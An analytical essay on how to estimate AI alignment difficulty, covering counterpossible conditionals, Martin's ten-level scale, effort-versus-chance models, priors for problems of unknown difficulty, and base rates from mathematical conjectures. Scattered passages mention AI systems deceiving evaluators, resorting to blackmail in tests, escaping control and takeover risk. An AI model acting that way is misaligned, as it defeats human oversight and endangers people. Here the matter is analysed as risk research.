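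"If alignment is hard, these tests mislead" is an indicative conditional, and a researcher needs only a conditional credence to use it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that she has credence 0.2 that alignment is hard, and credence 0.12 that it is hard and a system passes its tests anyway. Her credence that the system passes if alignment is hard is then 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6. She can calculate this without knowing whether alignment could have been hard, as long as her model of credence lets her have credence 0.2 that it is hard. A model with impossible worlds does.

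Probability theory cannot handle a condition that holds nowhere in the model, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson explains in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. Everything would count as following from such a condition, so "the system passes" and "the system fails" would both have a conditional probability of 1, although the two probabilities must add up to 1.

Someone who has concluded that alignment is easy might explain why the tests were good by saying, "If alignment had been hard, this system would have failed." This is a subjunctive conditional. If alignment could not have been hard, it is also a counterpossible, a subjunctive conditional whose if-clause could not have been true.

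### Why the standard theory makes every counterpossible true

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard theory of subjunctive conditionals in the late 1960s and early 1970s. To evaluate "if the coin had landed tails, she would have lost her bet", we consider the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the coin landed tails. The conditional is true if she loses in all of them. When the if-clause is impossible, there are no such worlds, so there can be no exceptions and the conditional is true whatever its main clause. Similarly, logicians count "every unicorn is a fish" as true because there are no unicorns.

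The usual test case involves the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, meaning that he had constructed a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can do this with a ruler and compass. Now compare two sentences:

- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in South America would not have cared.

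Most people think the first is false, because the children would never have heard about it. On the standard theory, both are true. Likewise, if alignment could not have been hard, the theory implies that "if alignment were hard, this system would have failed" and "if alignment were hard, this system would have passed" are both true.

Williamson accepts this result and gives a short argument for it. The truth of a subjunctive conditional should depend only on whether the main clause holds in the possible worlds where the if-clause does. If there are no such worlds, changing the main clause can't make a difference, so the conditionals with that if-clause must be all true or all false. But "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have squared the circle" is trivially true, so every conditional with that if-clause is true.

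He adds that a conditional can be true for this reason and still be informative. Someone who wonders whether Plato and Socrates were the same man might hear from a person he trusts that if they had been, 2 + 2 would have been 5. From this, the listener can work out that they could not have been the same man.

Williamson's best evidence comes from proofs by contradiction, such as the proof that there is no largest prime. For any prime p, the number p! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p. Dividing p! + 1 by any prime up to p leaves a remainder of 1, so if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would have no smaller prime factor and would be prime. But p! + 1 is larger than p, so if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would also be composite. It can't be both, so there is no largest prime. Mathematicians accept both conditionals, though the two have the same impossible if-clause and incompatible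 main clauses.

Williamson suggests that the first Hobbes sentence seems false because people evaluate conditionals by a rule of thumb. They imagine that the if-clause is true, see what they would then believe, and reject the conditional if its then-clause conflicts with those beliefs. This works well for possible if-clauses but can fail for impossible ones. For example, "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be divisible by 3" seems false, because two neighbouring numbers can't both be multiples of 3. But 288 is a multiple of 3, so if 289 were too, the difference between them would also be divisible by 3. That difference is 1, so every whole number would be divisible by 3, including 290. People reject the conditional because they think of the short argument against it before the longer one for it.

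According to *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026), the broader worry behind this explanation is that if such rules of thumb sometimes produce false intuitions, philosophers who build theories to match their intuitions are overfitting to data that contain errors.

### Comparing impossible worlds

Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, still looks at the most similar worlds but includes impossible ones. An impossible world where Hobbes secretly squared the circle and almost everything else stayed the same is much more like ours than one where every claim is true. The sick children don't care in the more similar world, so it is false that they would have cared if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle.

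Nolan wants such worlds mainly because people need to reason about theories that may be necessarily false. Mathematicians disagree about which axioms are true of sets, and if mathematical truths are necessary, at least one side in each real disagreement believes something impossible. Yet each side can work out what would be true if the other were right. One standard axiom rules out sets that contain themselves. If it were false, some sets might contain themselves, but 1 would still not equal 2. Nolan keeps classical logic and changes only the theory of conditionals to get this result.

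The proof about primes is the main difficulty for this approach. If we consider impossible worlds where "p is the largest prime" is true but its consequences needn't be, it is unclear why p! + 1 would be prime there. In *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (2017), Berto, French and colleagues reply that context determines which facts we hold fixed. In a proof, people hold fixed what they know about addition and multiplication, which makes both conditionals true. When discussing whether there is a greatest number, they might instead say that if there were a greatest number, there would be a greatest prime, and no longer hold fixed that every number has a successor.

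Williamson objects that one could use context to reject almost any valid argument. He also thinks that hearing "p! + 1 would be both prime and composite" should make people switch to a context in which arithmetic can vary, yet they still find the proof compelling. This challenge is fair but not decisive, because people following the proof are looking for a contradiction, which gives them a good reason to keep the arithmetic fixed when they find one.

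Berto and colleagues also dispute the rule of thumb. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" seems false, and so does "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday". If people rejected a counterpossible only because they had accepted its opposite, they couldn't reject both. Williamson could answer that people find no reason to accept either sentence and mistake this for a reason to think both false. That seems possible, but it makes his explanation more complicated.

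### Counterpossibles in mathematics and biology

Some researchers have looked for evidence in science, where more depends on these judgements. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny 2018) uses the theory of computability. Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide which sentences of first-order logic are logical truths. Nor can any algorithm decide which computer programs eventually stop or which sentences of arithmetic are true. Mathematicians also compare these problems. If there were an algorithm for first-order logic, there would be one for telling which programs stop, but still not one for arithmetic. Algorithms are abstract objects, so if one doesn't exist, it couldn't have existed, which makes these conditionals counterpossibles. If every counterpossible were true, an algorithm for any one of the three problems would yield algorithms for the other two, and the comparison would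 be pointless.

A defender of the standard theory can restate the comparison with an if-clause that describes something possible. The if-clause supposes that a program has access to an "oracle", a device that somehow contains the right answer to every question about first-order logic. The program could then work out which programs stop, but not which sentences of arithmetic are true. Mathematicians define the comparison this way in formal work.

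Jenny replies that this changes the subject. In a textbook, the logician Hartley Rogers rejected one formal definition of the comparison because it didn't fit the informal idea, so mathematicians must understand that idea apart from any formal definition. This is convincing on that point, but the informal idea might not need an impossible if-clause either. The idea could simply be that a method exists for turning answers to one problem into answers to another. Dickson (2022) argues in *Against Vacuism* that the same kind of reasoning produces non-trivial counterpossibles in mathematics more generally.

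Some experimental evidence also comes from *Counterpossibles in Science* (2023), a different paper with the same main title as Jenny's. It reports a study in which 86 biologists read two conditionals based on a well-known biological model. Many philosophers would call both if-clauses impossible. The biologists consistently judged one conditional true and the other false, and explained their answers by the mathematical relationship between each conditional's two clauses. Whether they thought the if-clause was possible made no detectable difference.

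This suggests that the biologists distinguished the two conditionals not merely because they took the if-clause to be possible. The result doesn't refute Williamson, because his rule of thumb also predicts that people will ignore whether an if-clause is possible. Experiments can show how people judge counterpossibles, but both sides already agree that many of them seem false.

### Restating the claim about alignment

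The disagreement matters in practice for anyone who takes subjunctive claims about alignment at face value. Suppose a researcher is sure that alignment is easy, but has credence 0.5 that it could have been hard. Assuming it could have been, she gives probability 0.6 to "if alignment had been hard, this system would have failed its tests" and 0.4 to "if alignment had been hard, this system would have passed them". On the standard theory, both conditionals are true if alignment could not have been hard. Her credence in the first should therefore be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and in the second 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Most of the 0.8 comes from her doubt that alignment could have been hard, so it is weaker support for the tests than it looks.

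She can usually avoid this by saying what would have been different.

| Restated if-clause | Could it have been true? | How to investigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers used a different network architecture | Yes | Train networks of both kinds and compare them |
| The training data rewarded convincing mistakes more often | Yes | Vary the data and repeat the training |
| Developers put less effort into safety training | Yes | Remove some of that training and test the result |
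| The same program, data, seed and order of arithmetic gave a deceptive network | No, unless they really do | Repeating the run can only give the same network |

Both theories treat the first three rows the same way if we assume, as Berto and colleagues do, that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. Most practical claims about difficulty belong in these rows, because developers want to know what would happen if they changed something. For example, "if Anthropic had not added training data to discourage blackmail, its models would have resorted to it more often in tests" has a possible if-clause, since the company could have left the data out. The if-clause is possible even though the behavior of a network trained without the data may be a mathematical fact.

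The last row can't be restated without changing its subject. It covers both single training runs and general mathematical facts, such as how often a fixed training program produces deceptive networks across all its random seeds. Suppose the program never produces them, and a researcher says, "We were lucky. If this program had favoured deceptive networks, our tests would have missed them." Replacing the if-clause with "if we had used a different program" makes the claim about the other program, much as Jenny thinks that introducing an oracle changes the subject in computability theory.

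If we allow impossible worlds, the researcher's claim can be true or false, but we still have to decide which worlds are most similar to ours. Suppose seed 42 had produced a deceptive network. If seed 43 had not, developers might have noticed the difference between runs, but if every seed had, they would have learned nothing by repeating the training. Jenny can use the mathematics of computability to decide which impossible worlds are similar, but we have no comparable theory of neural network training. Until the researcher says what else she would change, it is unclear what would make her claim true.

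The researcher's remark may only be a claim about evidence. *Counterpossibles (not only) for dispositionalists* defends the view that when a counterpossible isn't trivially true, people are reading it epistemically, as a claim about knowledge or evidence. On this reading, her remark expresses the conditional credence she had before she knew how the program behaved. If at that point she gave the tests a 70% chance of missing any deception in the program's networks, she can still report that figure after learning that the program never produces deceptive ones. To check whether 70% was reasonable, she could run the tests on model organisms trained to deceive.

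## Is alignment difficulty a fixed quantity or does it depend on what people do?

The question "how hard is alignment?" has no definite answer until we specify the kind of AI system, how capable it is, what counts as success, and how much time and effort people can spend. People who ask whether we live in a world where alignment is easy or hard treat the difficulty as already fixed.

### Hard work and poor odds

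Difficulty is always relative to some person or group. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, accepts this and adds that "difficult" has at least two meanings: a task may take a lot of intense effort, or people may be likely to fail at it. He imagines a dying boy who asks his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire, and his mother to hit two home runs in her weekend softball game. The father's task takes far more effort, but he knows how to do it. The mother will try no harder than usual and will probably fail.

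Alignment could be hard in either way. If it is like the tree, governments can deal with it by paying for enough work, but a well-funded project may still fail if it is like the home runs.

### A scale of ten levels

In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023), Martin replaced the landmarks on Olah's scale, such as the steam engine, with alignment techniques. Each level corresponds to the technique that would be sufficient to align AI powerful enough to transform society.

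| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, if nobody gives the system a clearly bad goal |
| 2 | Careful reinforcement learning from human feedback |
| 3 | The same, with extra feedback from AI systems that simulate human judges ("constitutional AI") |
| 4 | "Scalable oversight", methods for judging work that people can't judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants have helped to improve |
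| 6 | Oversight that also looks inside the network for signs of deception |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how systems generalise from their training |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the approach behind today's neural networks |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible in principle |

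The scale has two major breaks. Above level 3, Martin assumes that a system which understands its situation and earns perfect ratings from people has probably learned to deceive them. Above level 7, systems become more capable so suddenly that existing techniques stop working before anyone can replace them.

Martin defines alignment difficulty as the complexity and effort needed to make a system conform to human values and expectations well enough to reduce the risks from unaligned AI. But the levels rank techniques by which problems they can solve, not directly by effort, and Martin allows that looking inside networks (level 6) might be easier to develop than scalable oversight (level 4). Martin also suspects that the steps between levels are unequal, with large jumps from level 5 to 6 and from level 7 to 8.

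A system's level also depends on how capable it is. In 2023 Martin placed GPT-4 between levels 2 and 3, but thought a slightly more capable successor might be at level 5. So someone can believe, as Hubinger does, both that current models are mostly well aligned and that alignment is a hard problem.

### How good is good enough?

Much also depends on what "well enough" means in the definition. Martin gives two readings. A technique might have to keep working however capable systems become, or it might only have to work for systems that can reduce the remaining risk. Those systems could do alignment research, strengthen defences against cyberattacks or expose misbehaviour in other AI systems.

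Suppose that human feedback is enough to align any system up to the level of a good human researcher, and that beyond this point developers also need to look inside the network. The difficulty is level 6 if a technique has to work at every capability, but only level 2 if systems as good as human researchers could reduce the remaining risk, even though the facts about networks are the same. Leike can therefore accept that nobody knows of a technique that works at every capability and still think the problem is manageable.

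In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a standard between these two. By his definition, people solve the problem if they build superintelligent agents and can get the main benefits from them without AI systems seizing control. They don't need to be able to do the same with even more capable systems, keep up with reckless competitors or guarantee safety forever. Carlsmith points out that a developer could meet this standard too late to prevent a disaster, for example because someone else's rogue system is already loose.

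The essay *alignment is infinite* argues that the whole problem has no finite difficulty, because people who keep becoming more intelligent will keep meeting new ways of thinking that no fixed procedure could prepare them for. On this view, asking how much work alignment will take is like asking how much work it would take to finish mathematics. However, the essay accepts that narrower problems are finite, and developers deciding whether to build a particular system face one of these.

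We also need to specify the kind of system. In one example, the essay calls the problem of creating a system that is smarter than humanity and fine to create "quite solvable", partly because humanity next year will be such a system. The wording includes that system, even though nobody who worries about alignment has it in mind.

### A fixed table and a choice of cell

*How difficult is AI Alignment?*, the 2024 sequel to Martin's scale, contains a strong argument that difficulty is fixed. Once we specify a system's architecture, its tasks, and all its training data and feedback, whether it will perform those tasks as intended "becomes a matter of logical necessity". If we also specify the random seed and the order of arithmetic operations, no one can change whether the method works.

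Developers choose both the method and the architecture. The sequel suggests that constitutional AI might be enough to align a plain language model but fail for an equally capable agent built with reinforcement learning. It also suggests that a system of several connected language models might be easier to align than one large network, because people can see more of how it reaches decisions.

These two views are compatible if each combination of methods and effort has a fixed result, and people choose the combination. The table gives an invented example for systems at one level of capability, judged by one standard of success.

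| Kind of system | Success after one year of safety work | Success after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Several connected language models | 50% | 90% |
| One large network | 20% | 60% |

Two researchers could agree on all four numbers and still give overall probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 if they expect developers to make different choices. Those choices hardly matter at either end of Martin's scale, because almost every number in the table is high at level 1 and every number is 0 at level 10.

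Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, evidently thinks that choices matter a great deal. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% with almost no dedicated effort, and his low estimate of 7%, mentioned earlier, is for a plan that allows ten years for safety work. He doesn't know the true table, so each figure also reflects his uncertainty about what a given amount of work would achieve.

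The weakness of this compromise is that "five years of safety work" doesn't specify a method. What researchers discover in five years depends on who they are, which ideas they try and how lucky they get. Money can't always replace time either, since some experiments can't start until others have finished. Only the results of fully specified methods are fixed, so each number in the table is already an average over the methods researchers might find.

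The order of developers' actions may also matter. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes an "Alignment Drift Hypothesis", under which a system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications. This could happen even if developers select modifications that score well on alignment tests, provided that the tests are unreliable and never change. If the hypothesis is right, two developers who finish with the same training method could get different results because of what they did earlier, and the function would need the system's whole history as an input.

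Other facts affect difficulty without changing how any network responds to training. In a comment under *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, its author says that the balance between attack and defence in future technology may be the most important influence on how hard the risk-reducing tasks are. If computers turned out to be easy to defend, people could reduce the risk with less capable systems, which are presumably easier to align.

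Stephen McAleese has therefore proposed two separate scales, one for how hard the tasks are and one for how complex the feedback must be. The sequel rejects this because people who expect one to be high usually expect the same of the other. They reason that if alignment is hard, other developers' systems will be more dangerous, so aligned systems will have to do more to protect against them. McAleese's proposal still seems better, because people's estimates of the two quantities can be correlated even if the quantities themselves are not.

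Describing alignment difficulty as a fixed function is useful only if a few inputs explain most of the differences in results. Adding more inputs can always make the description fit, but with enough of them it would also fit steam engines or almost anything else, and we would learn very little from it. For example, "alignment is hard for systems this capable" would be a good summary if capability explained most of the differences, but misleading if careful developers succeeded where hasty ones failed.

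### Failing at an easy problem

Hubinger is optimistic about alignment if it is only as hard as the steam engine was. A critic disagrees, citing the steam-powered vehicle that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769 after four years of work. Cugnot hadn't included brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and he is said to have driven the vehicle into a wall. The critic asks us to imagine attempting the same project knowing that any serious mistake will kill us. We could learn a lot from earlier steam pumps, but not that the vehicle needed brakes.

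The critic describes two ways alignment could fail even if it is easy. In one, techniques that worked on the previous model fail on a much more capable one. Developers could fix the fault with some tinkering, but the new system escapes first. In the other, a developer knows how to align the system but skips the work, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. The critic roughly estimates a 10% chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction even if alignment is easy and the techniques carry over to superintelligent systems.

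The hurried developer is a convincing example of failure at an easy problem. A method that would work exists, and the developer decides not to use it. In the table, the numbers are high, but the developer picks a bad cell.

The case of the escaping system is less clear. Repairing a fault takes little effort when you can try again, but succeeding on the first attempt may be very unlikely. By von Kriegstein's definitions, the problem is then easy in the sense of needing little effort but difficult in the sense of having poor odds. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* treats having only one chance as characteristic of levels 8 to 10, whereas the critic includes it in a world where alignment is easy. Someone using the paper's scale could therefore agree with the critic about everything that will happen and still disagree about whether alignment is easy.

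### How much difference effort can make

If the outcome is largely settled, extra effort may seem pointless. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) presents Carlo Leonardo Attubato's model of this idea. Suppose you are campaigning for a bill and think it has a 50% chance of passing. The council members might be undecided, or they might all be about to follow a mayor who has made up his mind, though you don't know which way. Your credence is 50% in both cases, but lobbying the members is more likely to help if they are undecided.

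In the model, p is the "objective" chance of success without your extra effort. Forethought explains this as the share of worlds almost identical to ours in which things go well. The log-odds of success are ln(p / (1 − p)), and each unit of effort adds the same amount, α, to them. A small unit of effort therefore raises the chance of success by about

α × p(1 − p).

If α is 0.1, one unit of effort raises a 50% chance to about 52.5%, but raises a 1% chance to only about 1.1% and a 99% chance to about 99.1%.

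If you are unsure of p, you can average this effect over your credences. Let m be the mean of p. The average of p² is m² plus the variance, so the expected effect is

α × [m(1 − m) − variance].

If someone is certain that p is 0.5, the variance is 0 and the part in brackets is 0.25. If they instead think p is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.99, the mean is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.49² = 0.2401. The part in brackets is then 0.0099, about 1/25 as large.

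| Belief about p (the mean is always 0.5) | Variance | m(1 − m) − variance |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| U-shaped (the Jeffreys prior) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 or 0.99, equally likely | 0.2401 | 0.0099 |

The expected effect of effort becomes very small only when nearly all the credence is close to 0 or 1. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone who knows very little, favours extreme values but only halves the effect. Forethought applies the model to the chance that humanity achieves a mostly great future if it survives. Using the author's best guesses, the uncertainty reduces the expected effect by about 60%, a reduction he finds surprisingly small.

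The researcher in the earlier example had credence 0.3 that alignment is easy, 0.5 that it is intermediate and 0.2 that it is hard. If she puts the chance of success, p, at 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 in these scenarios, the weighted average of p(1 − p) is about 0.149. The intermediate scenario contributes 0.125 of this, or 84%, so most of the expected benefit of her work comes from the scenario in which the result is least settled.

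That conclusion depends on α being the same in every scenario. Forethought acknowledges that α varies enormously between problems and can vary within a single problem, and that the formula fails if α depends on p. It would fail, for example, if effort achieved nothing until it passed some threshold. The model also needs a meaningful objective chance and a clear unit of effort. Forethought thinks the model suits the question of humanity's long-term future fairly well, but is cautious about drawing large conclusions from it.

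Alignment may badly violate the assumption about α. Martin argues that work on an inadequate technique can do harm by making systems more capable and hiding their faults. Suppose that happens in the researcher's intermediate scenario, so that α is −0.1 there and 0.1 in the other two. Each unit of her effort then lowers the chance of success by about one percentage point in expectation. If α were 0.1 in all three scenarios, each unit would raise it by about 1.5 points.

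The model also assumes that the outcome is either success or failure. A reader commenting on a summary of *Is flourishing predetermined?* objects that the possibilities are "lumpier", with many outcomes between humanity merely surviving and settling distant galaxies. Alignment raises a similar problem, since Carlsmith's standard might be achievable while permanent safety is not. In that case, p could be middling for Carlsmith's standard and close to 0 for permanent safety.

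Even where the model applies, p can be far from 0 and 1 when it is already fixed whether each method works. Suppose method A always works and method B always fails, and developers choose A in half of the worlds almost identical to ours. Then p is 0.5, and persuading developers to use A could make a large difference. Conversely, the bill's outcome in the council example is hard to change because the mayor has made up his mind, even though nothing about the bill is mathematically settled.

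## What starting estimate of difficulty is reasonable for an unsolved problem?

The earlier examples used invented credences that alignment is easy, intermediate or hard. Someone choosing real credences needs a starting point, and may not know whether the problem will take a thousand hours of research or a billion. In 2014, researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a starting point in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He meant it for problems that need to be solved only once and can't easily be compared with others, such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling Goldbach's conjecture or writing down a precise description of human values.

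### An unknown threshold

In the model, each problem has a fixed threshold, D. People solve the problem completely once they have spent D units of resources, such as dollars or hours of work, and not at all before then. Nobody knows D even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test of such ignorance, Cotton-Barratt suggests that the probability of D falling between X and 10X should be no more than 30% for any X.

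If you have no idea of the scale, your beliefs should stay the same when you multiply every amount by a constant, for example by counting cents instead of dollars. D must then be as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. This gives the log-uniform prior, a starting distribution with density proportional to 1/D, in which any two ranges are equally likely if their upper and lower ends have the same ratio.

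There are infinitely many such ranges, so their probabilities can't sum to 1 unless we choose a lowest plausible difficulty, x, and a highest, y. The chance of success by the time people have spent z units is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose D lies between 1 and 1,000,000. The first 1,000 units have a 50% chance of solving the problem. If they fail, D must be above 1,000, and the chance that the next doubling (from 1,000 to 2,000) succeeds is

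ln 2 / ln(1,000,000 / 1,000) = ln 2 / ln 1,000,

or about 10%. One extra unit has a chance of only about 1 in 6,900.

Nobody's real beliefs would follow a flat distribution with such sharp edges. Cotton-Barratt expects them to form a smooth hump on a logarithmic scale, and offers the flat distribution as an approximation that is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of 2 near the middle.

An alternative is the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. It comes from a weaker form of the same argument, which requires rescaling to preserve the distribution's shape but not the probability of each range. After z units without success, the probability that D is more than k times z is k^(−α), where α is a constant. Each doubling of z therefore has the same chance of success, 1 − 2^(−α), which is 10% if α is about 0.152. In the example, this leaves a 35% chance that a million units won't be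 enough, which the log-uniform prior rules out. Ignorance of scale doesn't determine α, so Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating it from a broad range of solved problems.

### Problems that may have no solution

Both distributions assume that enough resources will solve the problem. A reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long he expected to practise a levitation spell from Harry Potter before it worked. Cotton-Barratt agreed that for problems that may have no solution, the model gives only the chance of success assuming a solution exists.

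Suppose that in the first example we also give a prior of 20% to the problem being insoluble. An insoluble problem was certain to survive the first 1,000 units, while a soluble one had a 50% chance of surviving them. The probability that the problem is insoluble is now

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The chance that the next doubling succeeds is 2/3 × 10%, or about 6.7%. The table continues the calculation.

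| Units spent without success | Probability of insolubility | Next doubling succeeds, if the problem is soluble | Next doubling succeeds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 15.1% | 8.6% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 30.1% | 12.0% |
| 500,000 | 83% | 100% | 16.7% |

The last column rises because of the upper limit, even though the problem looks less and less soluble. A soluble problem still unsolved after 500,000 units must be solved by 1,000,000. With the Pareto distribution and the same 20% prior, the chance falls from 8% at the start to 5.8% after 1,000 units and 4.1% after 100,000. So whether a long failure raises or lowers the chance of success in the next doubling depends on whether we have a real reason to believe in the limit.

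Cotton-Barratt thinks people can usually skip this calculation by directly estimating how likely the problem is to be insoluble and multiplying. That works if the estimate takes the failures into account. Someone who kept the original 20% estimate would get 8% for the doubling after 1,000 units instead of 6.7%.

### Which guesses matter most

In a sequel, Cotton-Barratt combines the two main guesses into a measure of how tractable a problem is. If p is the probability of success by the time total spending reaches y, and people have already spent z, tractability is

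p / ln(y/z).

Because the model is logarithmic, errors in the upper limit have little effect. In the example, raising the limit from a million to a billion only halves the chance of success in the next doubling. But tractability is proportional to p, so a problem that is 90% likely to be insoluble is a tenth as tractable as one that is certainly soluble. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt guesses a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. With annual spending of $5 billion and an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, this implies a return of about $22 per dollar. The calculation shows how to use the model, but its inputs are rough guesses.

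*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) uses similar reasoning to argue that problems differ less in tractability than people often suppose. Kwa's baseline is a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources. If a problem were ten times as tractable, one doubling would almost certainly solve it, and such problems are rare. If it were a tenth as tractable, people would need about a thousand times the resources for a 10% chance, and Kwa thinks humanity could do much better than that even on the Riemann hypothesis.

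Under the log-uniform prior, a 1% chance of success per doubling of effort would mean that a problem known to be soluble could take up to 2^100, or about 10^30, times the effort people have already put in. A chance that low is more plausible if the problem may be insoluble. Kwa makes an exception for such problems, and for those that nobody knows how to begin, such as teleportation.

The log-uniform prior is also a poor choice when people know something about how much work a problem requires. If part of a project is routine work that will take 1,000 units, D can't be below 1,000. If a slow method is sure to work for 100,000 units, the prior should put a large lump of probability at 100,000. A comment under Kwa's essay gives the example of producing COVID vaccines and distributing them to billions of people. Raising spending from $100 billion to $200 billion had an appreciable chance of achieving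 this, but raising it from $1 million to $2 million did not.

### Partial progress

In the threshold model, people learn only whether they have succeeded yet. Real researchers also prove special cases, build prototypes and see promising ideas fail. Cotton-Barratt is wary of treating answers to sub-questions as progress, because one remaining sub-question may contain nearly all the difficulty. But partial progress can still be evidence that D is small, if people would be more likely to see it when D is small than when D is large.

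Take the example after 1,000 units, with a 2/9 probability that D is between 1,000 and 10,000, 4/9 that it is higher and 1/3 that the problem is insoluble. Suppose the probability that researchers would have proved an important special case by now is 0.6 in the first case, 0.3 in the second and 0.1 in the third (these numbers are invented). If they have proved it, the chance that the next doubling, to 2,000 units, solves the problem rises from 6.7% to about 13%. If they haven't, it falls to about 4%. These results depend heavily on the three invented probabilities, which are hard to estimate for a problem unlike any other.

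### Deadlines

Some problems are worth solving only if people do so in time. finm (2024), in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, warns against relying on a single best guess of D in such cases. Suppose people have spent 1,000 units and will have spent 2,000 by the deadline. Someone whose best guess is that D is 2,100 might think that another 200 units would make all the difference. Under the prior with insolubility, they raise the chance of success by only

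2/3 × ln(2,200 / 2,000) / ln 1,000,

or about 0.9 percentage points. This may still be worth a great deal if the problem is important enough. In a reply, Cotton-Barratt points out that a single guess can also make extra work look worthless. If the best guess were 5,000, the same 200 units would seem to achieve nothing, although they would still add 0.9 points.

He also notes that extra work often makes a solution come sooner without changing whether it comes. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would be just as valid in 2060 as in 2040. But alignment might have a deadline, since a method that developers find after they have lost control of a powerful system could be useless.

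### How long conjectures last

Mathematical conjectures are a natural source of base rates, because people often record when each one was posed and settled. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. The group's statistical method accounts for conjectures that are still open. The results fit a half-life of 117 years, which means that about 0.6% of open conjectures are settled each year.

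Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also used a Wikipedia list. They found dates for 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60. A rate of about 1% a year fitted the data adequately, but so did several other distributions. They judged that they had too little data, and that mathematics had changed too much over the period it covered, to draw a meaningful conclusion.

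Both lists contain only conjectures that people remember. A conjecture that someone settles after two years may never become famous, so the lists probably make conjectures look harder than they are. But people may also forget old conjectures that nobody solved, and their absence would make conjectures look easier. Hisano and Sornette found signs that many conjectures with intermediate waiting times were missing.

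A 2012 paper's best guess was a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. That is the chance a constant 1% yearly rate gives for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But a forecast has to account for the years in which people have already failed. P versus NP was still open in 2012, and the same rate gives only about 11% for the remaining 12 years.

We can estimate α from these annual rates if we know how fast effort grew. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of recorded conjectures grew by about 2% a year, and thought the number of mathematicians had grown at a similar rate. If so, the total effort spent on an old conjecture doubles roughly every 35 years. A rate of 0.6% a year then means a chance of about 19% per doubling, and 1% a year means about 29%. Both are above Kwa's baseline of 10%, though neither is precise enough to show that his figure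 is wrong.

Laplace's rule of succession is more optimistic. If a conjecture has survived n years, the rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that someone will settle it in the next year, which is about 4.5% after 20 years and 1% after 100. It also implies a 50% chance that the conjecture will be settled by the time its age roughly doubles. To test the rule, a forecaster applied it to 206 open conjectures. It gives a 90% chance that mathematicians will settle between 6 and 16 of them in three years, and between 23 and 40 in ten. These ranges assume that the conjectures are independent, so a count outside them might only mean that something made many of the conjectures easier at once.

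### What AI has changed

AI may now be speeding up the solution of open problems, and its effect is easiest to see in the Erdős problems on Thomas Bloom's website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems moved from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, before AI systems were contributing much. That is about 7% of the list a year, far above the rate for famous conjectures. Some of those changes only recorded old solutions, and many Erdős problems had received little attention.

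Early reports of AI successes left out most of the failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) describes a database of successful and failed attempts, with a success rate of 1% to 2% in January, mostly on easier problems. For a better test, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that Bloom considered among the most difficult and interesting. Each attempt had a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and the model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

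| Attempts | Conjectures tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's agent, reported in May 2026 | 353 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 |
| Each of four other models, one attempt each | 68 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 68 | 5 |
| Anyone, by any method, up to 29 October 2026 | 68 | 17 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, DeepMind's nine results concern only seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously settled four. The other rows may understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page AI proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean.

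GPT-6 Astra's first run cost roughly $20,000, and all its attempts together cost over $220,000. Total spending therefore doubled about three and a half times and produced three more solutions, or a little over 1% of the remaining conjectures per doubling. That rate is well below Kwa's baseline, but it isn't a fair test of the threshold model, because many short attempts that each start afresh are not the same as one long attempt.

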